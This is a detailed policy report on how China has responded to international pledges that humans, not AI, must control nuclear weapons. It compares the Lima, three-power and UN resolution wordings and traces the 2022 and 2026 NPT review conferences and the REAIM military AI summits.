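# China's stance on multilateral statements affirming human control of nuclear weapons

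## What a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons promises

Since 2022, governments have issued several statements that people, and not artificial intelligence (AI), must control nuclear weapons. China's response has been uneven. It had no part in the paper that the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted in 2022 to a conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Nor did it endorse the Blueprint for Action, a document on military AI from a summit in Seoul in September 2024. But two months later, in Lima, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control of the systems through which governments command those weapons. China abstained. The other four states that the NPT recognises as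 possessing nuclear weapons, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted against it, although three of them had written the 2022 paper. Part of the explanation is that the texts commit governments to different things.

### The chain from warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a government learns of an attack and gives or withholds an order to use nuclear weapons. In simplified form, it has six steps: sensors detect a possible attack, officers assess whether it is real, advisers present options to the leader, the leader decides, staff turn the decision into an authenticated order, and crews launch.

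In practice, the boundary of the chain is unclear. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general. Governments also define NC3 differently. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring events, planning, deciding, and directing and managing forces. In China, they write, the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. A promise about "NC3 systems" could therefore cover more equipment in the United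 States than in China.

AI could be used at every step. In detection, software can pick a missile's signature out of noisy data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop where specialists agreed that AI is already used for some of this work, mainly in early warning and signal processing. A few months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to build AI directly into its NC3 systems. The two accounts probably use "AI" differently, because the workshop participants counted older rule-based programs, which fuse warning data from several command centres, as "classic AI". Any pledge that applies to AI is subject to the same uncertainty about what the term covers.

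Assessment is harder for a machine, since it must judge whether the signal is an attack, a malfunction or something harmless. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. There have been few nuclear crises on which to train a better system. Software can also miss a real attack.

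In the advice step, AI could summarise intelligence, predict an adversary's reaction or rank possible responses. The workshop participants rated planning, targeting and decision support as much riskier uses than maintenance and logistics. Some thought AI might give leaders more time to think, while others feared that quick machine analysis would push everyone to act faster. People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily, particularly under stress, a tendency known as automation bias.

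An AI could, in principle, replace the leader in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, whom Su and colleagues quote, has called replacing a human in this decision "currently impractical", which does not rule it out. Once a leader has decided, software could check the authentication codes, find a communication route that still works, send the order and, at the last step, prepare or fire the weapon.

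Two nuclear doctrines affect how fast all this must happen. No first use, China's declared policy, means never being the first to use nuclear weapons. Launch on warning means launching them when sensors detect an incoming attack, before it lands.

### Three wordings in three kinds of document

No treaty deals specifically with AI in nuclear forces. A treaty legally binds only the states that join it, which limits the reach of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to that treaty called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states, including China, had stayed away from the UN conference.

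A declaration that governments endorse creates no legal duty, but a government that departs from the standard it endorsed risks embarrassment. The Blueprint for Action is one such declaration. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that more than 60 countries endorsed it. A General Assembly resolution on disarmament records the view of the states that vote for it and recommends conduct to all states. It is not legally binding either, even where the text uses the word "demands".

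The Lima pledge has a looser form than any of these. The two presidents signed no common text, and each government published its own account. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that the two presidents "affirmed" the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words except for "stressed" in place of "affirmed". The matching wording is notable because the accounts differ on what surrounds it. The American account adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and the Chinese account does not.

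This is the decision wording. It does not mention AI, but both governments placed it in a paragraph on AI. In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described it as a step on "AI safety and risk" and said it was the first time the two countries had made the statement.

The broad wording comes from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), issued by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Blueprint for Action later copied it. The three governments undertook to keep "human control and involvement" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Here too the text does not mention AI, and the three governments described the practice as long-standing policy. The pledge extends beyond the decision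 itself to the information behind it and the carrying out of the order.

The systems wording appears in UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including those that integrate AI. In the next, it urged the nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies affirming this and promising that no such system would "autonomously initiate decisions" to use these weapons.

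In the preamble to the resolution, the Assembly took note of the decision wording as an affirmation by China and the United States, and urged "other similar explicit declarations". It then took note of the broad wording as the policy of France and the United Kingdom, leaving out the United States, which had co-written it. The drafters evidently knew that the two formulas differed, and they used neither in the operative part.

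### A warning with thirty minutes to run

A hypothetical case shows how much the three differ. Suppose a country prepared to launch on warning faces a missile with a flight time of about 30 minutes. Satellites detect the launch in minute 2. In minute 10 an AI program classifies the radar track as an attack on the country's missile silos, with 96 per cent confidence, and a duty officer has one minute to object. In minute 13 a second program ranks three responses and puts immediate retaliation first. The leader joins a call in minute 15 and orders retaliation in minute 21. In minute 22 software authenticates the order and routes it to the launch units, which fire in minute 25.

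| Step | Decision wording | Broad wording | Systems wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 10: AI classifies the track | No human required | Human required if the step is "critical to informing" the decision | Human control of the program required; a human check on each track, unclear |
| Minute 13: AI ranks the responses | No human required | Probably required, with the same doubt | Human control of the program required if it counts as part of the command system |
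| Minutes 15–21: leader decides | Human required | Human required by implication | Human required; the second paragraph rules out a system that starts the decision itself |
| Minute 22: software routes the order | No human required | Human required, since this is "executing"; the form of "involvement" is unclear | Human control of the network required; a human check on each message, unclear |
| Minute 25: units launch | No human required on a literal reading | Human required | Human required if launch equipment counts as part of the system |

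Under the decision wording, the country has kept its promise because a person made the decision. That is true even if the track was a satellite launch that the classifier misread and the leader started a nuclear war by mistake. The leader had six minutes, a high-confidence machine assessment and a ranked list, and the wording does not settle whether deciding under those conditions amounts to "control".

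A leader might instruct the system in peacetime to retaliate automatically whenever it detects a certain pattern of attack. A government could then argue that a human had made the decision in advance. The Lima sentence does not exclude this reading, though most people would find it a poor one. The second paragraph of resolution 80/23 comes much closer to excluding it, since the system would be starting the process itself.

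The broad wording would bring people into the steps around the decision, but how many steps it covers depends on two phrases. The first is "critical to informing". In the example, the satellites had already reported a launch, so a government could say that the radar classifier only confirmed what officers knew and was not critical. It could say the same of the satellite data, since the radar confirmed that. If the phrase instead includes everything the leader sees, because all of it informs the decision, the pledge covers most of the warning network. The second phrase is "control and involvement". The duty officer with a minute to object is involved in some sense, but may only be watching if the officer has no independent data and has never seen the program make an error. Su and colleagues observe that no state has yet fully specified which actions must remain under human control.

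"Oversight" in the systems wording is similarly vague. It could mean that a supervisor approves each output, that a supervisor can switch the program off, or that an engineer tests it every year. States have partly addressed this question in the UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons, where they have listed abilities that a human operator should keep, such as limiting a weapon's targets and the duration of its use, and interrupting or deactivating it. Nobody has formally applied that list to nuclear command.

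The broad wording and the systems wording overlap, but neither fully contains the other. The broad wording covers actions and requires a person to take part in each critical one. The systems wording covers equipment and applies at all times, including to a communications network on a quiet day. On a generous reading, a country could satisfy the systems wording with strict testing and an off switch, even if no person looked at the individual radar track in minute 10. The broad wording, read strictly, would require a person to look at it.

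The texts also differ on decision time. The 2022 paper includes a separate commitment to keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The Lima sentence includes no such commitment, and in resolution 80/23 concern about "shortened action and response windows" appears only in the preamble. Much of the difficulty in the example comes from launch on warning, which, as Shanahan notes, can compress the process to minutes where other scenarios would allow days or weeks. A state that plans to absorb an attack before responding can more easily keep a human involved at each step.

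### Why a state might take the first wording and refuse the others

A government that keeps its leader in charge of nuclear use gives up almost nothing by pledging human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge covers only that decision, not warning, analysis, communications or launch equipment, where armed forces have practical reasons to want AI. A military can use AI to try to detect missiles sooner or find mobile launchers more reliably and still make the Lima pledge in good faith.

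The broad wording is more demanding in two ways. First, it could limit how much a government automates warning and decision support, including with software that does not yet exist, and cautious planners dislike giving up options they cannot foresee. Second, once a state has promised human involvement in every critical action, other governments can ask which actions it regards as critical, and an honest answer would describe its chain of command. Nuclear-armed states differ widely in how they authorise the use of nuclear weapons and in how much they disclose about it, as Su and colleagues point out in their paper on advancing governance. More secretive states would have more to lose by answering honestly.

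The systems wording explicitly urges states to publish doctrine on the subject and, "without prejudice to national security", to tell relevant forums how they implement it. A government might agree with everything it says about human control and still object to the General Assembly setting terms for its command systems.

A state's rejection of the wider texts is therefore weak evidence that it wants machines to make the decision. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are the clearest example, since all three wrote the broad wording and then voted against the systems wording. The United States put the broad sentence into the first draft of a declaration on military AI in early 2023, but removed it before the launch that November after consulting other governments. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons worried that a principle of human control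 might legitimize a human decision to use them.

The same reasoning limits what can be inferred from a country's acceptance of the decision wording. The wording rules out giving a machine launch authority, which is valuable. Shanahan regards automated launch authority as one of the gravest dangers, but also as well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". In Shanahan's account, the subtler dangers are flawed outputs that spread from one system to another and intelligence that AI has coloured before it reaches the leader. The agreement in Lima does not show how China or the United States approaches those dangers.

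### Why nobody can readily check

Nuclear arms control has mostly dealt with things that outsiders can see or count, such as missile silos that satellites can photograph and declared sites that inspectors can visit. AI is harder to observe. Su and colleagues explain that it need not change a weapon system's physical signature at all. A radar station with an AI classifier, for example, looks like one without it. Even an inspector who knew that an AI program was present would struggle to establish how far it had shaped a particular judgement, or what the people nearby had contributed.

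In the invented case, an inspector who visited the warning centre a week earlier would have found an officer at a console. To learn whether that officer truly controlled the classification, the inspector would need the software, its thresholds, the officer's instructions and the records of past alarms. A government that handed these over would be showing a potential enemy how to fool its warning system. And the software could change the day after the visit. Su and colleagues conclude that the access needed for verification is practically impossible, even among cooperating states.

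The problem affects all three wordings, even the narrowest, because nobody outside a government can confirm that its leader would make the choice. But the consequences grow with the scope of the promise. A side that honours the decision wording while the other secretly does not has given up an option it probably never wanted. If the same happens with the broad wording, the side that honours it strictly may have a slower warning network. A suspicious government could reasonably accept the first risk but not the second.

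Outsiders can still check whether a state has published a policy, whether it repeats the policy after a change of leader, and whether its officers describe their work in ways that fit. The resolution's request for published doctrine would produce this kind of evidence, but a government's account of its systems is useful mainly when the government itself knows what they do. Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems can shape the picture that reaches nuclear decision-makers without their knowledge. A government could then break the broad wording without noticing and report in good faith that it had kept it.

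## The NPT review conferences of 2022 and 2026

Outsiders cannot inspect how a government uses AI in its nuclear command, so they depend on what it is willing to say publicly. At the NPT review conferences, held every five years, the five nuclear-weapon states answer for their policies to nearly every other government. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and international inspectors check that they comply. The five promise in Article VI to pursue disarmament, but the treaty provides no inspectors or deadline for this, so the other parties use the conferences to press them for specific commitments.

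### Why one objection is enough

Each conference lasts about four weeks and tries to agree on a final document that assesses how the parties have carried out the treaty and sets out further steps. The document is not treaty law, but governments cite it for decades. In May 2026 they were still arguing over whether the five nuclear-weapon states should reaffirm a promise they made in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary by Sethi and Samudra (2026) for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. A sentence on human control in a final document would have tied China and Russia politically to the same words as the three Western powers, in front of 186 other states.

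The conference rules allow a vote on matters of substance after all efforts at consensus have failed, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. The states without nuclear weapons could easily outvote the five nuclear-weapon states but could not make them disarm. A text on nuclear weapons that the five had rejected would lack the support of the only governments able to carry it out.

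The drawback of consensus is that any party can block the whole document, which also covers reactors, inspections and regional conflicts. The first conference, in 1975, reached consensus with Soviet and American cooperation, and the second failed after the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026* from MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue.

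A government's position is harder to read from the outcome of a review conference than from a General Assembly vote, where every state present has to choose between yes, no and abstention. At a review conference, a paragraph on AI can disappear because of a dispute about a power station, and a government that dislikes the paragraph may never have to speak against it.

### The three-power statement of 2022

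The tenth review conference, which the pandemic had delayed from 2020, ran from 1 to 26 August 2022, about five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a paper to it dated 29 July. They presented the paper as carrying forward a January statement by the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But they also called on Russia, one of the five, to end its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric and behaviour".

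Little of the paper concerns human control. In a section on arms control, the three governments supported treaties with reciprocal verification and the entry into force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They also asked all relevant states to join them in voluntarily halting production of fissile material for weapons. China is the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states that has never announced such a halt, so the request applied to it even though the paper does not name China.

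The human-control sentence is seventh in a list of nine measures to reduce nuclear risks. The other measures include dialogue between nuclear and non-nuclear states, secure communication channels between the five capitals, and the publication of nuclear doctrine, budgets and modernisation plans, which the three states encouraged others to match. They introduced the list by offering to work with others on measures that the conference could endorse, so the sentence both stated their own national policies and made a proposal to other states.

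The three governments presented these measures alongside a defence of nuclear deterrence. They wrote that nuclear weapons, as long as they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war". They would consider using them only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, which leaves open first use against a conventional attack. By contrast, they rejected nuclear threats made for "military coercion, intimidation or blackmail". Their argument fits a pattern identified in *Nuclear Responsibilities and the NPT* (2025), by the British research organisation BASIC, in which NPT parties frequently claim responsibility to justify their own practices while calling the conduct of others irresponsible.

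It is unclear from the paper whether the three states asked China to join. China would have been unlikely to sign the text as it stood. It had not condemned the invasion, its declared policy of no first use conflicts with the passage on self-defence, and it does not accept a general duty to publish information about its forces. A government could object to all of these points and still agree with the sentence on human control. The three might have tested this by offering that sentence separately, but they submitted it as one item in a package. China's absence from the paper is therefore poor evidence of what it thought about machines in nuclear command.

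For the preparatory meetings before the 2026 conference, China submitted papers on reducing nuclear risks, no first use, arms control, and guarantees that nuclear-weapon states would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them, but none specifically on human control. In *Statement on Nuclear Disarmament by Sun Xiaobo* (2025), the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department told the last of these meetings that states could discuss risk reduction and transparency, but that these subjects could not become the core of the review cycle or replace disarmament. Western governments had listed human control as a risk-reduction measure, which placed it in a category that China ranked below its own priorities.

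The 2022 conference failed for reasons unrelated to AI. Russia blocked consensus over language on its takeover of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Without a final document, the parties endorsed none of the measures the three governments had proposed, and the human-control sentence remained the stated policy of those three.

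### What China brought to New York in 2026

The eleventh conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February, and the United States and Israel had attacked Iran later that month. China prepared a national report, two speeches and a list of proposals for the final document, but only the report mentions AI.

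China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* on 21 April 2026. In a paragraph on strategic stability that also mentioned two joint statements with Russia, the government recalled that Xi and Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also included the point about prudent and responsible military AI, in nearly the same words as the White House had used. China's own account of the Lima meeting had omitted that point.

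The change is small, but outsiders can use it as evidence. China repeated the pledge to all parties to the treaty seventeen months after first making it, when the president it had made it to was out of office. The pledge still covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Elsewhere in the report, the government wrote that control of its nuclear forces is highly centralised and that they carry out the orders of the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi that directs the armed forces. It said the forces keep a moderate level of alert in normal times and raise it on the Commission's order when the country is under nuclear threat. It also listed early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it is improving.

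A reader can infer from the report that people give the order to launch, but it does not cover what software contributes to warning or to transmitting orders, or which of those steps need a person. On transparency in general, the government wrote that states should disclose information voluntarily and according to their own circumstances, because inappropriate disclosure could undermine stability.

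China then had several chances to make a proposal on human control. Sun (2026), in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, set out China's priorities in the general debate on 29 April without mentioning AI. The first was to prevent nuclear war, for which Sun recommended a treaty or political statement on no first use. Sun also demanded that the states with the largest arsenals disarm first, criticised American missile defences, and warned against Japan acquiring nuclear weapons.

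A day later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026). Its 25 elements range from no first use to the waste water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, but none concerns AI or human control. The omission is more significant than it would be in a speech, because the paper lists what China wanted all parties to adopt. China had reported the Lima pledge to the conference only nine days earlier, but did not ask the conference to take it up.

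In the ninth element, China asked the parties to stress that no transparency or risk-reduction measure applies universally, which could count against a common pledge. On 1 May the Chinese delegation (2026) told Main Committee I, which deals with disarmament, that there was "no one size fits all answer" on transparency. A state could agree that humans must control nuclear weapons and still use this principle to resist a single formula for all five nuclear-weapon states.

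On 12 May, during talks on the first draft of the final document, China proposed amendments. According to CGTN (2026), the international arm of Chinese state television, they would have reaffirmed earlier disarmament agreements and called on nuclear-weapon states to give up permanent possession of their weapons. China also wanted the conference to express concern about officials in an unnamed non-nuclear state who had advocated acquiring nuclear weapons, a charge Sun had made against Japan. The draft had a paragraph on human control, but CGTN reported no amendment on AI. The report may have left out minor proposals, but state television would have had good reason to mention a Chinese attempt to strengthen that paragraph.

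### A paragraph that lasted two weeks

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced the first draft unusually early (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). That draft and the next two contained language on human control.

| Draft | Date in May 2026 | Language on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Zero | 6 | A call for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times, and for talks on the risks of emerging technologies |
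| Rev.1 | 13 | A call for human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons, with a welcome for nuclear-weapon states' statements to that effect and a specific reference to AI |
| Rev.2 | 17 | A call for "full and effective" human control at all times, and for measures against the risks of AI |
| Rev.3 | 21 | None; one reference to discussions on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies |
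| Rev.4 | 22 | None; the same kind of general reference |

The wording for Rev.1 comes from *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an unofficial comparison by an unnamed user. Its text for Draft Zero matches other accounts, which is some reason to trust the rest. If it is accurate, Rev.1 brought the conference close to something China had already accepted. Viet had changed the object of control from the weapons to the decision to use them, as in the Lima pledge. Under Rev.1, the parties would also have welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' own statements, and China had just included its statement in a report to the conference. The one addition that might have troubled Beijing was "involvement", a word from the three-power statement.

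Many states backed Draft Zero's language, and several wanted a firmer requirement that the five nuclear-weapon states keep effective human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Some complained that the draft did too little about AI in command and control. Sethi and Samudra list the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of the language. Cambodia stressed that no state could delegate the decision to an automated system.

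Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary, and Viet dropped it. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that in Rev.3 Viet also replaced a call on the five to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war with a call to "explore voluntary measures". A new clause stated that there are no one-size-fits-all measures.

That clause closely resembles China's working paper and its speech of 1 May, and Viet may well have added it to satisfy Beijing, among others. But the clause concerns risk reduction in general, and other nuclear-weapon states had their own reasons to want it, so it does not show that China asked Viet to remove the reference to human control.

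The record of 18 May, when the parties discussed Rev.2, is similarly ambiguous. Rev.2 still had the language on human control. According to an automatic transcript by the United Nations (2026), the Chinese representative was waiting for instructions from Beijing. The representative called the text a working basis that was still some way from consensus, and suggested that all parties accept deletions and set aside their disputes. China also supported a Russian amendment to the opening paragraph that would have kept the description of the treaty as the cornerstone of the non-proliferation regime but removed the mention of the disarmament regime.

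Three days later Viet cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. China had asked for deletions in general, and the human-control paragraph was among those removed, but so were several that China wanted. The United Nations' report on the closing meeting, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists a successor to New START and no first use among the subjects in the initial draft that were missing from Rev.4. Because so many paragraphs were cut, the removal of one is weak evidence of any single government's wishes.

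Sethi and Samudra argue that by refusing even a softer formula, the nuclear-armed states showed that they want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. But their account names only Russia as an objector, and InDepthNews (2026) states that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts. There is better evidence that the five nuclear-weapon states acted together on disarmament negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* holds that they jointly forced out passages that would have committed them to begin such negotiations.

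The other four can be criticized for passivity. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had each accepted some pledge of human control before the conference, but neither Sethi and Samudra nor InDepthNews describes any of them defending the paragraph against Russia. China may have privately welcomed the deletion, been indifferent to it, or been unwilling to oppose Russia over a subject it had not raised itself. Much of the bargaining took place in private consultations, and the public record does not show which explanation is correct.

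### The end of the conference

On 22 May the parties closed the conference without a final document, the third review conference in a row to end without one. Viet, the conference president, never put Rev.4 to a decision. Asked afterwards who had blocked consensus, Viet said that nobody had, because the parties had not reached one.

The main dispute concerned a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Arms Control Today, for its news report *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

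AI played no part in the collapse. Viet had removed the human-control paragraph the day before, so even if Iran and the United States had reached a compromise, the parties would have adopted a text with no commitment on human control. *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (Arms Control Today, 2026) later concluded that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons despite the growing debate about it.

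In the final hours, China took a recorded position on a matter that bears indirectly on AI. Rev.3 had included a plan to give each of the five a session at future review conferences, where other parties would question it about its national report, with the UN disarmament office collecting questions in advance. Mexico or Switzerland could then have asked China and the United States which steps in their command chains a person must control. Elbahtimy notes that the five had collectively been reluctant to accept the plan.

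On the last day, the United States proposed taking the paragraphs on strengthening the review process out of the failed document and adopting them as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but China's representative replied that selecting one part of the package was not feasible, and Russia also rejected the proposal. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran blocked the decision.

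China's argument has some merit, because governments often accept one part of such a text in exchange for another. China objected to the procedure, and nothing in the UN report suggests that anyone was thinking about AI. But China helped stop a measure that would have exposed its nuclear policy to regular questions. The next review conference is due in 2031.

### Whether the United States still stands by the 2022 sentence

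The General Assembly left the United States out when it credited the broad wording in resolution 80/23, which raises the question of whether Washington still holds to that wording.

The 2026 conference gives only a partial answer. The American representative said in closing that the United States had been prepared to join a consensus on Rev.4, which no longer contained the human-control language. The United States therefore did not make the language a condition of joining consensus. This does not amount to withdrawing support for it, since many governments that wanted the paragraph might also have accepted Rev.4 to save the conference. In the UN report, the American closing remarks cover Iran, the review process and arms control but do not mention human control.

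Both American commitments on human control of nuclear weapons, the 2022 sentence and the Lima pledge, date from the Biden administration. Neither is a treaty, and a later administration can let either lapse without announcing it. China repeated the Lima pledge in its report to the 2026 conference. Judging by the closing meeting, the United States neither repeated nor disowned the broader sentence it had brought to the 2022 conference.

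## The military AI summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

Most supporters of the broad wording endorsed it outside the NPT, at a series of summits on military AI. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments endorsed a text that included it, but China did not. The text did not ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons, although one widely read headline reported that China had refused such a ban. China's foreign ministry gave no reason for not endorsing the text.

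### How a government joins a summit text

The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch government (2023) counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Lee reported in the Reuters article *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that the organisers wanted to keep any single nation from dominating the discussion. Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026.

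Each summit has ended with a document that governments can endorse by letting the hosts add their country's name to a public list. Endorsing involves no vote, treaty signature or ratification, and governments can do it after the summit. None of the three documents has a procedure for accepting only part of the text or recording a reservation, so a government that dislikes one clause must either endorse the whole document or decline.

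A single objection cannot block the text at these summits, as it can at an NPT review conference. In Seoul, about a third of the governments present did not endorse the document, and the hosts adopted it anyway. The results are harder to study because a government can decline to endorse a text without saying why, whereas delegations in the UN General Assembly often give a short statement of their reasons, called an explanation of vote.

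| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsing governments | About 60 | 61 | 35 at the close, 45 by July |
| Clause on nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

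### The Hague: a text that China endorsed

The Call to Action (REAIM 2023) has 25 points, none of which contains the word "nuclear". The first sixteen mostly record shared views, for example that nobody can fully anticipate how AI will affect military affairs. The other nine are invitations, such as one for states to develop national strategies for responsible military AI.

Two points come close to affirming human control. In the sixth, the endorsers promised to work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" involving military AI. In the twelfth, they reiterated the importance of human oversight, while acknowledging that people have limited time and capacity. Neither point commits the endorsers to having a person make any particular decision. A commander can be accountable for an attack that software chose and the commander had no time to review.

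The endorsers also agreed that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage. A government could accept all of this without changing any programme. Reuters reported in *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* that human rights experts and academics complained at the time that the text did not address AI-guided drones or the risk that an AI could escalate a conflict.

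China was among the endorsers, though sources differ on the total. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), put it at more than 60 countries in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, a Just Security article from the following month, gives 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Courthouse News, reporting on the day, also named China as a signatory and counted twenty countries that had attended without signing.

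Waldersee (2026) writes in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report on the third summit, that around 60 nations "excluding China" had endorsed a document at the two earlier summits. That is true only of Seoul, as Reuters' report from The Hague shows.

China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 even though an American ally in NATO hosted the summit, another American ally co-hosted it, and the organisers had left out Russia. China also told the meeting that it would rather work through the United Nations. These conditions were therefore not enough to keep it from joining. But the Call to Action asked for so little that the endorsement does not show how much China would accept from the same hosts.

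### The American declaration and its missing sentence

The United States used the summit in The Hague to publish its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version, of 16 February 2023, applied the broad wording to every country. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quoted the declaration on its release as stating that "States should maintain human control and involvement" over all the critical actions that the three-power statement had covered a year earlier.

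No other government publicly signed the February version of the American declaration, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), a comparison of the two texts by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The United States then negotiated changes with potential supporters and relaunched the declaration on 1 November 2023 with about thirty of them. By March 2024, more than 50 countries had joined.

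None of the ten measures in the November version of the declaration concerns nuclear weapons. The full text is in a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration.

Depp, much like Su and colleagues, writes that the sentence was deleted because many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons. If these accounts are right, governments willing to work with Washington on military AI removed the sentence, and China had no part in the deletion.

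China did not join either the February or the November version of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The endorsers are largely European states and American allies, with some others such as Libya, Malawi and Singapore. The November version contained no promise of human control of nuclear weapons, so some accounts of China's record are mistaken to count its absence from that version as another refusal to make one. In February, the only thing to join was a statement of American views.

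Some of the surviving measures could still apply to nuclear command without naming it. In measure C, the endorsing states agree that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications", which would include software that identifies incoming missiles. Steene and Jenks point out that the measure does not cover use. Under it, a senior official would have to review a missile-warning program before the armed forces installed it, but nobody would have to check its individual alarms. Measure J covers safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a misbehaving system.

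Depp thought the missing sentence important enough to pursue elsewhere, above all in the regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon states, where China and Russia would have to respond to it. If they refused it, Depp suggested, the three Western powers could build support among the other parties to the NPT. Six months later the sentence reappeared at a REAIM summit with an added phrase.

### Seoul: one clause in twenty paragraphs

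The Blueprint for Action from REAIM (2024) has twenty numbered paragraphs in three parts. In the first, on peace and security, the endorsers describe the benefits and risks of military AI and identify uses that need particular attention, such as AI-enabled weapons and cyber operations. The second is about responsible use, and the third is about how governments should continue discussing military AI.

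Paragraph 5, in the first part, covers nuclear weapons. It opens with the need to stop AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, then states the hope that AI will support disarmament. The broad wording follows, introduced as "especially crucial", and the paragraph ends with the caveat "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

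The caveat addresses the objection that led to the sentence's removal from the American declaration, and the drafters probably added it for that reason. It lets a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons agree that people must control them in the meantime, without accepting that a person may rightly use them. Some governments without nuclear weapons that had objected to the sentence in 2023 may therefore have found it acceptable in 2024.

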